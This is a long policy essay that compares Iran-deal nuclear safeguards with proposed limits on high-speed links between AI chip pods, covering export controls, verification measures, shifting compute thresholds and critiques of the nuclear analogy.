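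On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Nvidia has not explained the decision, although it had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the previous quarter. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the older chips needed no further restrictions.

Over four years, the United States went from allowing unlicensed exports of a chip with slow links to licensing exports of a chip with full-speed links. At each step, the decisions of the two governments and the manufacturer mattered more than the chip's design.

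### Chips already sold

Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 freely for about a year before the 2023 rule required a licence for new sales. The rule did not affect chips already in China, which buyers could use for as long as the hardware lasted. DeepSeek published V3, which it trained on H800s, more than a year after the rule came out. A regulator that discovers a mistake in a fixed limit can usually correct it only for the next generation of chips.

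Buyers can also change what they build from permitted parts. One company warned in its comments on the first rule that the operator of a Chinese computing centre could upgrade it past the supercomputer threshold after an exporter had checked it. Without inspectors, the exporter would have no way of knowing about the upgrade.

The United States has since tried to restrict the use of chips it had already allowed companies to buy. Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that this supplied 24% of China's AI computing. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned about such rentals, and the agency replied in 2023 that it shared the concern, but it did not close the gap until November 2026. Foreign owners who already rent out significant amounts of restricted computing power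 to Chinese clients have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those clients.

This method works on owners in places like Malaysia because they risk fines, prosecution or trade blacklisting. It would have little effect on an H800 owner in China whose government supports its use of the chips. It also changes who may use a chip without changing the chip's speed.

### A much milder cut than the proposed cap

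Nvidia cut link speed by a third on the A800 and by a little over half on the H800. The proposed limits between pods are tens of thousands of times lower than what conventional training uses, so DeepSeek's success with the H800 does not show that such a cap would fail. DeepSeek mainly coped by overlapping communication with calculation, which helps when an exchange takes seconds but cannot hide one that takes 15 days.

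Nvidia slowed the links inside a server but left buyers free to connect servers through ordinary fast networks. An interconnect limit would instead keep the links inside a pod at full speed and cap the connections leaving it. The H800 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether such a pod could serve users normally under a tight external cap.

Low-communication training is the main threat to that cap, but the trade also tested it poorly. H800 owners had fast networks between their servers, so they had little need to develop such methods at full scale. The trade did not test resistance to tampering, because nobody inspected the chips after delivery to see whether owners had tried to restore the missing speed.

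## Which nuclear safeguards carry over to capped computing hardware

Most of the measures negotiators applied to Iran's nuclear plants have counterparts in a data centre with capped links between its pods. So do the aid and supply arrangements that helped convert research reactors.

| Nuclear measure | Hardware counterpart | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pipework between cascades | No fast cables between pods, or a limiting device on them | cables now; limiting devices at prototype stage | the owner can reconnect the pods |
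| Surplus centrifuges in monitored storage | Surplus chips and network equipment under seal | seals and cameras exist | the parts still work |
| Concrete in the Arak vessel, resin in centrifuge pipes | Links permanently disabled inside the chip | years of development | the owner can obtain new chips |
| Cap on centrifuges, with one-for-one replacement | Cap on chips, with one-for-one replacement | needs a register and inspectors | newer chips do more work |
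| Monitoring of rotor production | Monitoring of chip and limiter production | feasible for AI chips, harder for ordinary network parts | hardware made before monitoring began |
| Agreed output test for each centrifuge type | Agreed test for each type of chip and limiter | tests are easy to write, but no standard exists | new software changes the results |
| Continuous enrichment monitors | Taps, traffic meters and power sensors | early designs and prototypes | they sit close to secrets |
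| Joint approval of reactor and fuel designs | Joint approval of limiters and chip security | no joint body | slow, and needs rivals to cooperate |
| Help with reactor conversion | Help with refitting data centres | mainly a matter of money | the owner can delay |
| Assured fuel supply | Assured supply of chips or computing services | export licensing exists | buyers can find other suppliers |
| Expiry dates | Review dates, or permissions that lapse | treaty clauses now, secure chip updates later | a limit may end before a successor is ready |

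A measure prevents misuse if the owner cannot train a large model across many pods even if it tries. It slows misuse if the owner first has to do extra work, and it reveals misuse if other governments learn of the attempt. No measure in the table prevents misuse by itself while the owner controls the building. The measures differ in how much work the owner would need to do to undo them and in how soon outsiders would notice.

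The text of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in USIP's *The Final Deal*, states that its provisions set no precedent for any other state. That clause protects the legal position of other countries, but engineers can still borrow the deal's methods.

### Cables, seals and destroyed parts

Removing the fast cables between pods slows a large training run, much as removing the pipes between cascades at Fordow made further enrichment slower to resume. The owner keeps every machine. To restore the network, a crew would have to fetch cables and switches (the devices that route data between servers), connect them and test them, which might take days or weeks at a large site.

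Iran needed far longer to refit the wing it had cleared at Fordow than to restart the one where centrifuges still stood. An agreement could similarly lengthen the time an owner needs to restore full speed by requiring the removal of the switches and the servers' fast network cards as well as the cables. A limiting device provides less delay, because the rest of the network is fast and the owner only has to remove the device. The two-speed switch that Scher and Thiergart propose is even easier to reverse. Its main value is that an inspector can see its position, so it does more to reveal misuse than to slow it.

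Storing surplus parts is quick and lets the owner keep them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges by 16 January 2016. About 2,000 of them came from Fordow and went into storage at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Cameras and seals reveal any withdrawal, but only while inspectors can see the footage. The owner can reverse the measure by carrying the parts back and reconnecting them.

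Destroying surplus network equipment would delay an owner little more than storing it, because many companies make switches and cables for ordinary customers and the owner could buy more. Surplus AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so destroying them would delay an owner much longer, but few governments would agree to it. Storage works better for chips than for centrifuges in one respect, because chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's H100 has more than three times the processing score of the A100 it succeeded, so a chip that has spent five years under seal would probably add little to a frontier training run. An agreement should still require chips to be stored far from any data centre that could use them, as JINSA wanted for Iran's centrifuges.

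Permanent disabling comes closest to prevention, but only for the part disabled, as with the concrete-filled vessel at Arak. In most servers, the links that leave a pod run through replaceable network cards, so an owner whose card had its ports destroyed could simply replace the card. A lasting restriction would have to be inside the chip, or inside an enclosure that shuts the chip down when opened. Reversing it would require new chips or a successful attack on the protection.

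Permanent disabling would make any mistake in pod size permanent too, so it suits older chips, which already serve known models, better than new ones.

### Counting chips, watching factories and testing

The limit on Iran's centrifuges slowed the country by capping the work its plant could do each year. An interconnect limit needs a cap on the number of chips for the same reason, because once an owner reconnects its pods, the length of a training run depends on how many chips are on the site. DeepSeek-V3's main run took 54 days on 2,048 chips. On 20,000 chips of the same type, it would take five or six days if the work divided perfectly, and somewhat longer in practice. A newer frontier model would need far more computing than V3, but more chips would shorten its training too. The more interconnect-limited chips a state owns, the less warning others have after it removes the limit.

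Chips fail regularly, so a cap on their number needs a replacement rule like the one at Natanz. An inspector would check the failed chip's serial number against a register, take the chip away and admit one new chip. This would reveal an owner who falsely reported failures to build a secret reserve. To evade the rule, the owner would need chips that had never been on the register. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, and two include caps on chip production.

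Inspectors could monitor the AI chip supply chain as they monitored Iran's production of centrifuge rotors, because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could now track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and that nobody could hide a factory capable of making frontier chips. Only three of the eight proposals, however, include chip factory inspections.

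Cold War arms control provides a closer precedent for this than Iran does. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Neither side needed to enter the other's production lines. But an AI chip fits in a briefcase, so checks at the gate would not be enough. Inspectors would have to count chips inside the packaging plants, where technicians join processors to their memory.

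Ordinary switches and cables come from many factories, so monitoring their production is much harder. Monitoring the production of limiting devices would be more practical, and would stop owners from installing counterfeits that let more data through. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, list a compromised manufacturing process among the ways to defeat such hardware, along with diverting devices to a secret data centre and tampering with them at a known one. Monitoring production would help reveal the first two, but detecting tampering at a data centre would require inspections there.

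Monitoring new production also cannot show whether a state has declared all its existing hardware, an objection Albright raised about Iran's rotors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

The performance tests for centrifuges would also transfer. An inspector would choose a pod at random, check that its layout was normal, and have the owner run an agreed training job and an agreed inference job while both sides measured the results. This would show whether a cap still separated training from inference, without slowing anything. An owner could cheat by running poor software during the test. Negotiators could make this harder by varying the computing jobs, as Iran and the IAEA varied the flow of gas.

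The tests would also have to be frequent, because software improvements make chips faster at inference. A limit based on the results should apply to total capacity and should not guarantee a minimum number of machines, since that guarantee would have let Iran exceed its intended total by using faster centrifuges.

### Meters and the secrets they expose

Several kinds of continuous meter could do for a data centre what the online enrichment monitor did at Natanz. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three:

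- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do
- taps on the links between chips
- sensors, which record power use and similar signals

The sensors would work somewhat like the IAEA's material accounts. A trusted group of computers would repeat a sample of the owner's declared work to check that the declaration was accurate. Power readings would then show whether the site had done any undeclared work.

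Engineers could add taps and sensors to chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think a state could probably get around all three kinds of meter until researchers make substantial progress. Meters also only reveal misuse and don't prevent it, and an owner can stop the monitoring by refusing access, as Iran did in 2021. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

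Owners object that inspectors and their devices would collect secrets along with evidence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sets out this objection for an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. The same facts show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

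Daley argues that this problem reinforces itself. A government that fears spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side had to decide how much uncertainty it could accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

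One answer to the objection is that states have accepted worse exposure before. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Another answer is that the Iran deal required every party to observe the IAEA's rules on protecting information.

With cryptography, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is valid while the other sees only the result, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Daley wants a broader guarantee, which he calls filterability, that the inspected side could check what a monitoring system had collected, kept and passed on. He considers filterability unproven against a hostile state and expects any system to leak some information.

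Owners worried about spying should find a physical cap on traffic between pods easier to accept than a meter, whose records would show how busy a service was at every hour. A cap requires no traffic records. The inspector has to confirm that the cap is in place and that no other link leaves the pod, which reveals the layout of the room but little about the work.

### Approval, help, supply and expiry

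Joint approval slows misuse by keeping designs with known loopholes out of use. Governments would have to approve the limiting device, the chip's security features and the enclosure around them, much as the Joint Commission had to approve the Arak design. An owner could still build different hardware, so inspectors would also have to compare the installed hardware with the approved design.

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rivals to agree on a design. They could adapt existing security hardware, but manufacturers usually build it for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers. They could design new hardware together and justify each choice, which would make a back door hard to hide. Or each side could supply its own version of a security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed. Each side could also build the protective enclosures for the other's chips,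 since it would want them to be hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie think some duplication would be affordable if security added, say, 10% to a chip's cost rather than 5%.

The body that approves hardware designs also gains power over the hardware's owners. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines 128 arms-control agreements and finds that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance grow together, while the power to contest decisions grows more slowly. Owners of capped hardware would need a way to contest the body's decisions, such as the dispute procedure that Iran could invoke over the Arak reactor.

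No joint body exists for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification.

Helping owners convert makes a limit easier to accept, but does not itself slow or reveal misuse. The data-centre equivalent of denser reactor fuel would be research into running larger models efficiently on small pods, and governments could also pay for refitting. Someone other than the owner should judge when a replacement is ready, because FRM II's operator did much of the work on which its own obligation to convert depended. Suppliers should also take back the old network equipment, as the United States and Russia took back spent fuel, because an owner who keeps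 it can reverse the conversion by reinstalling it.

Offering supplies in exchange for limits gives the supplier leverage. The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, which endorsed the Iran deal, encouraged states to take part in civil nuclear projects with Iran. A computing agreement could offer chips, spare parts or rented computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and manufacturers could earn more. Chip exporters could hold back each shipment until inspectors had accounted for the previous one, as the Iran deal required for the Tehran reactor's fuel. This would slow an owner who wanted more hardware, but chips already delivered would keep working, and the owner could turn to another supplier.

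Expiry dates made the 2015 limits easier to accept but later weakened them. The Security Council's resolution was also due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, according to the text in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. The European governments finished restoring UN sanctions only weeks before that date.

A cap on links would need much more frequent review, because chips and training methods change within a couple of years. Aarne and Petrie propose that the rules installed on chips should expire unless the parties renew them, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback. If negotiations failed, the chips would return to that baseline, whereas Iran's limits would have ended on schedule. Expiry would not help if the owner had already defeated the chip's protection.

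### Are slowing and revealing enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten define success as preventing violations with high confidence at every monitored site large enough to break an agreement. If monitoring could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off while inspectors continuously verified that they stayed off. As a last resort, the whole site would close. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which disable chips on command.

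This view depends on how much harm one violation could do. A state that breaks a nuclear agreement to make one bomb has only one untested weapon. Researchers who fear superintelligent AI think that a single training run could end in disaster, and its owner could quickly copy the resulting model. Daley does not ask for prevention, but he cautions that detection provides information but no warning if it comes after the owner has finished and copied the model.

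A shutdown stops training while it lasts, but a government that expels the inspectors can turn the power back on, probably faster than it could rebuild a network. Like the other measures, a verified shutdown therefore slows and reveals misuse by a government. It prevents misuse by a company if the government enforces the limit.

A kill switch under international control could work even after inspectors had left. But few governments would want chips that foreigners could switch off. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A kill switch would also need on-chip security, which they expect states can defeat for now.

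Safeguards that slow or reveal a violation work only if they give other governments time to respond. For capped hardware, that time is roughly how long the owner needs to restore the fast links and finish the training run, if inspectors notice the work at once. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, it could be as little as a week or two on 20,000 chips. The Iran deal aimed for at least a year. Daley therefore calls for monitoring during training, a fast process for demanding access, and consequences agreed in advance, such as more inspections or suspended market access.

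Whether a few weeks would be enough depends mainly on whether one training run could be decisive. If a run could produce a model that nobody can control, or give its owner a lasting lead, those who want prevention have the stronger case. Daley limits his proposal to a world in which both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises against designing verification around the worst case, though it accepts that governments find this advice hard to follow when the stakes are high.

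Panda and McKeon also distinguish between two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while arms-control inspectors check that states are keeping limits they have agreed with one another. Capped hardware could need either kind. The continuous meters and material accounts come from the IAEA, but an agreement between the United States and China would bind both sides, like the missile treaties. Panda and McKeon see politics as the main obstacle to strong verification in both cases. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government also has the best chance of preventing misuse at home, because it has legal authority over the hardware's owners.

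Baker's history supports starting with modest checks. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspections began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start almost immediately because they need no new technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects research done now to lower the cost of later agreements and ease security concerns. Harack sees the most severe political obstacles in regulating mobile AI devices in weapons, so fixed data centres are a better place to begin.

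Panda and McKeon likewise want the technical work to begin before an agreement looks likely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. Daley recommends joint testing and cites the scientists who spent two decades developing methods that later went into the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. A limiting device would suit an early test because its task is narrow. Experts from both countries could try to defeat it on a rented cluster that held no secrets, and measure how long they took to restore full speed.

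## Which nuclear safeguards do not carry over

Every measure borrowed from Iran's plants relies on the assumption that computing power behaves like enrichment capacity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this comparison. It compares the factories that turn raw materials into chips to the mines and mills that turn ore into uranium concentrate. It also compares training, which raises a model's capability, to enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge because it does the work, with data as the material, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. The paper lists physical limits on the links between chips as one way to enforce rules on training, although its co-authors disagree about which of their options are desirable.

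Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use the radiation measurements that much nuclear accounting relies on. A limit on the links between pods has further difficulties, starting with the line it is meant to enforce.

### A threshold that moves

Making a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes a little over 5,000 separative work units (SWU), and better centrifuges do not reduce that figure. But the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

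Gains in training efficiency weaken a cap on links between pods because the cap does not limit computation inside a pod. A pod of 128 H100 chips needs about three months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it 25 years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same pod could reach the same capability in under four months after four years of progress. At the fastest estimated rate, one year of progress would cut the time to five months. Past rates may not continue, but the estimates vary so widely that negotiators would struggle to say how long any pod size would stay safe. Barnett expects governments to respond by monitoring ever smaller clusters, which would become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough for such training.

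Some potentially dangerous models already take little computing to train. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The same pod could do that much computing in about nine days. The 2023 US executive order on AI accounted for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one.

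The 20% enrichment limit is also less fixed than it looks. Officials chose it partly for convenience, and the dispute over HALEU is about whether it holds for large quantities. Centrifuges improved too, so Iran's long-term plan tied the number of IR-4s to their measured output. Governments could likewise tighten a computing cap as chips and methods improve. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, because they can become too strict as well as too loose.

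Regular review could deal with faster chips, because inspectors can measure a chip's speed. Training methods are harder to track, because a state that finds a more efficient one has no reason to disclose it. The negotiators with Iran had to account for changes in the output of each machine, but the amount of work needed to enrich enough uranium for a weapon was fixed. In a computing agreement, the amount of work needed to train a given model also changes, and one side may learn of the change long before the other.

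How much this matters depends on what a government fears. Sastry and colleagues note that the computing needed for any fixed capability falls over time, while the computing needed for the most capable models keeps rising. A capped pod would therefore stay behind the frontier even after it could reach a particular dangerous capability. That might satisfy a government worried about losing a race, but not one worried about a specific capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

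Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models that reason in this way matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much computing on some science and mathematics tests. A cap on links does not affect this gain, because all the additional work is inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) thinks that moving computing from the first large training run to serving users could undermine rules based on training thresholds, but finds the effects more ambiguous if developers use that computing to run models as part of further training.

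### Serving users can feed training

A research reactor running on low-enriched uranium does not enrich its fuel, and operators can remove any plutonium it makes with the spent fuel. A data centre that serves a model produces text, which developers can use, together with evidence of how well the model performed, to train the model further.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference the most, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and making those attempts is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the attempts took 49% of training time in a basic test and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. It also cites other measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. Developers make the attempts with the same software that serves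 customers, so a site limited to serving would still be equipped for a large part of this training.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already trains its Composer model on customers' use of it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own figures for modest gains in an existing product, and they do not show that a developer could reach the frontier this way.

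Other researchers want to generalize the practice. The system in *CLaaS* (2026) updates an AI agent from the stream of tasks it performs after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes the broader claim that deploying a model more widely gives a company richer material for improving it.

A cap on links would slow this cycle mainly by delaying the return of improved weights to the pods that serve users. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, sending each pod new weights every five hours would take about 75 MB per second, 75 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. But an agreement has to let owners load models, and the switch that Scher and Thiergart suggested, which would allow a fast connection every 48 hours, would also allow a new version every two days. Inspectors could admit only weights they had approved, but this would delay ordinary corrections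 and updates. Negotiators would have to decide how much improvement counts as permitted use.

Ordinary conversations are not always good training data. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the training software needs the probability the model gave each token, calculated in a way that matches the software's own arithmetic. Attempts by an older version of the model are also less useful for training the current one. A stock of transcripts therefore loses some of its value as the model changes, while low-enriched uranium keeps its value for decades.

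An enrichment plant is a closer precedent for a capped data centre than a converted reactor is. A plant that makes reactor fuel does about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium without breaking any rule, which is why the Iran deal capped the stockpile of enriched uranium as well as the number of centrifuges. Nobody has a similar way to cap a data centre's stock of transcripts, because researchers cannot say how much of a future training run a given collection would replace, and an owner who hands over one copy can keep another.

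How long a limit is likely to last depends on which precedent fits. A reactor owner who has given up HEU cannot go back to it without a new supply, and most owners who converted had governments that wanted them to convert. Iran kept its centrifuges and enriched past the 3.67% limit at an existing plant within days of deciding to. The owner of a capped data centre would be in a position more like Iran's, because it would keep the chips and staff and go on learning from its users.

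### A product that anyone can copy

Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect the traces it leaves, such as the particles they found at Fordow. A state can also give up its uranium permanently, as Iran did with most of its stock under the 2015 deal.

A trained model is a file, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely save many copies on different machines during training. If a state trained a forbidden model and then offered to delete it, other governments could not confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem and notes that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

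A model also needs far less equipment to run than to train. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inference-only hardware is what the owner of a secretly trained model would need. A converted reactor is of no use for delivering or detonating a bomb made elsewhere, but a capped data centre could run a forbidden model for millions of users. The cap would not reveal this because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge, it cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

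Publishing the weights makes the problem worse. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb* that intelligence agencies can usually notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, while almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Sastry and colleagues add that knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to make. Published weights let a person with moderate skills skip training the model, which is the most expensive step. The developer's safety training can also be removed, as researchers did with a version of Meta's Llama 2 using $200 and one chip.

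Inspectors can lose track of uranium too, as they have in Iran, but the amount is finite and each kilogram can be used only once.

Another reply is that if nobody can recall a dangerous model, governments should limit training before such a model exists, and a cap on links does that. Sastry and colleagues similarly urge governments to adopt controls before advanced weights become widely available. Ord's work is also somewhat reassuring, because if the best performance comes to require a great deal of inference, a copied model will be worth less to someone with only a few chips. That would help against thieves and small groups, but not against a state with a large data centre.

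A cap on training is enforceable only if inspectors discover violations while training is under way, because an agreement could not reverse a completed run. The Iran deal could begin by undoing years of enrichment because other countries could take the uranium away. A computing agreement would have to accept the models that already exist.

### Millions of chips already installed

The research reactor programme took more than 45 years to reach 111 conversions and closures, even though it dealt with one building at a time. None of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips was built with a fixed group, and researchers could not trace about 4.5 million of them to an owner. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary customers, but the total is about 2,200 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

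| | Research reactors using HEU | Frontier AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | about 200 on the programme's list in 2014 | about 20.2 million |
| Main owners | universities and state laboratories | companies |
| Loss under the limit | up to 10% of neutrons at FRM II, once its new fuel is ready | training across pods takes at least 13 to 100 times as long |
| What happens to the old stock | suppliers take back the fuel | the chips stay, with slower connections or under seal |
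| Who has paid | mostly governments | nobody yet |

Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so tracking most of it would be feasible. The remainder might still be enough for one large training run. Smuggled chips may have left no records. Governments that expect a ban might buy chips in advance, and they may refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centres.

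The commercial value of the chips is a greater obstacle than their number. Operators were glad to be rid of spent HEU, but AI chips earn money, and their owners can move them between training and serving as demand changes. A cap takes away that flexibility even from companies that never intended to break a rule. Governments could compensate these companies, as they paid to develop denser reactor fuel, but they would be paying them to give up their main business of building better models.

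The performance loss would also fall on different parties. Individual reactor operators lost some performance through conversion, and Chinese buyers got slower chips under an export rule they had not agreed to. A joint agreement would most affect the United States and China, which Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 to hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing. The two governments could not simply order their own laboratories to comply, as they can with weapons, because companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

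HEU bought in 1965 would still work today, but a chip a few years old adds little to a frontier training run. If new chips were limited to fixed groups, most of the world's computing power might therefore fall under the limit within a few product generations, without anyone surrendering old hardware. Chip production is also easier to regulate because it is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, while a single company handles some steps in making AI chips. Data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the most advanced chips made in 2022, so a rule could cover them without affecting ordinary computers.

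More efficient training weakens this reply, because it also makes old chips more useful. If efficiency triples each year, a cluster of uncapped chips that is too small to train a dangerous model today might be large enough in three or four years. Sastry and colleagues add that a determined developer might one day link many gaming chips together, and a rule limited to data-centre hardware would not cover those.

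### The dispute over the comparison

Several critics reject nuclear models for AI altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. The article argues that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. It favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

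They also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even one crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They accept that superintelligence might create a similar step, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The difference matters for hardware limits in particular. Negotiators could calculate a breakout time for Iran because 25 kilograms of uranium-235 gave them a target. No comparable amount of computing marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so the 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty are a cautious choice and do not measure a known danger.

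Klyman and Piliero are more sympathetic to controls on hardware. They accept that training AI needs a finite physical input that few countries can make. Their main objection is that AI lacks the clear line between peaceful and military use that nuclear programmes have. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose, but research reactors ran for decades on uranium enriched to 93%, and several countries planned to reuse plutonium in power reactors. Their point about AI still holds, because a model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a neurotoxin, and a cap on links between chips does not separate those uses.

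*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and offers a limited defence of the practice. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if nuclear technology and AI are not closely similar. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a successful nuclear measure would fail for AI is also useful.

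One study she reviews, of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, concludes that technical differences between permitted and forbidden AI systems will be crucial for verification. A cap on links is an attempt to create such a difference. Another concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A ban on large training runs could face the same objection from any country whose models were behind when the ban began.

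Other authors think more of the nuclear comparison holds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the parallel between training and enrichment to support an international agency and an agreement on chips, though it argues that there is no need to commit to them soon because stronger export controls would keep the option open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules backed by inspection. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, makes the proposal that depends least on special hardware. It would put inspectors inside AI companies, with the right to question staff and examine equipment, as regulators already do at nuclear plants and banks.

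The critics' arguments are strongest against a general non-proliferation system for AI, which would have to control finished models as well as hardware. They are weaker against capped hardware, which relies on the narrower claim that large training runs need many chips with fast connections. The critics' doubts about smuggling and algorithms still apply, because either could make that claim false.

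### The argument that the window is closing

Barnett argues that this is already happening. Governments may one day decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. Barnett bases the regime he has in mind on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

He sorts the threats to such a regime by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could change their minds about inspections or repair defeated monitoring. Recovering widely scattered chips, or containing new methods of training across distant sites, would be difficult. Undoing progress in algorithms, or the creation of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible. Iran's nuclear programme partly fits this pattern, since its centrifuges are easier to remove than its engineers' experience.

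Barnett points out that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train over slow connections, that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and that companies are trying to automate AI research. He accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they come from the same institute that drafted the treaty. His own range for efficiency gains is wide enough to change the conclusion. If gains are about 60-fold a year, a cap on links could be out of date before governments finish negotiating it. If they are about threefold, governments might have several years, enough to test limiting devices and perhaps to begin building fixed groups into new chips.

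Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, and that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. The AI Frontiers critics say much the same about export controls. On this view, a cap that lasted only a few years could still be worth having if governments used the time to prepare.

Barnett's immediate proposals are to track chips, keep their production concentrated, fund research on monitoring and begin talks between the United States and China. He considers these less burdensome than a halt. One of them would immediately discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting from large cloud companies. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch, but a few companies would control more of the world's computing. Sastry and colleagues list that concentration of power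 among the main risks of governing AI through hardware.
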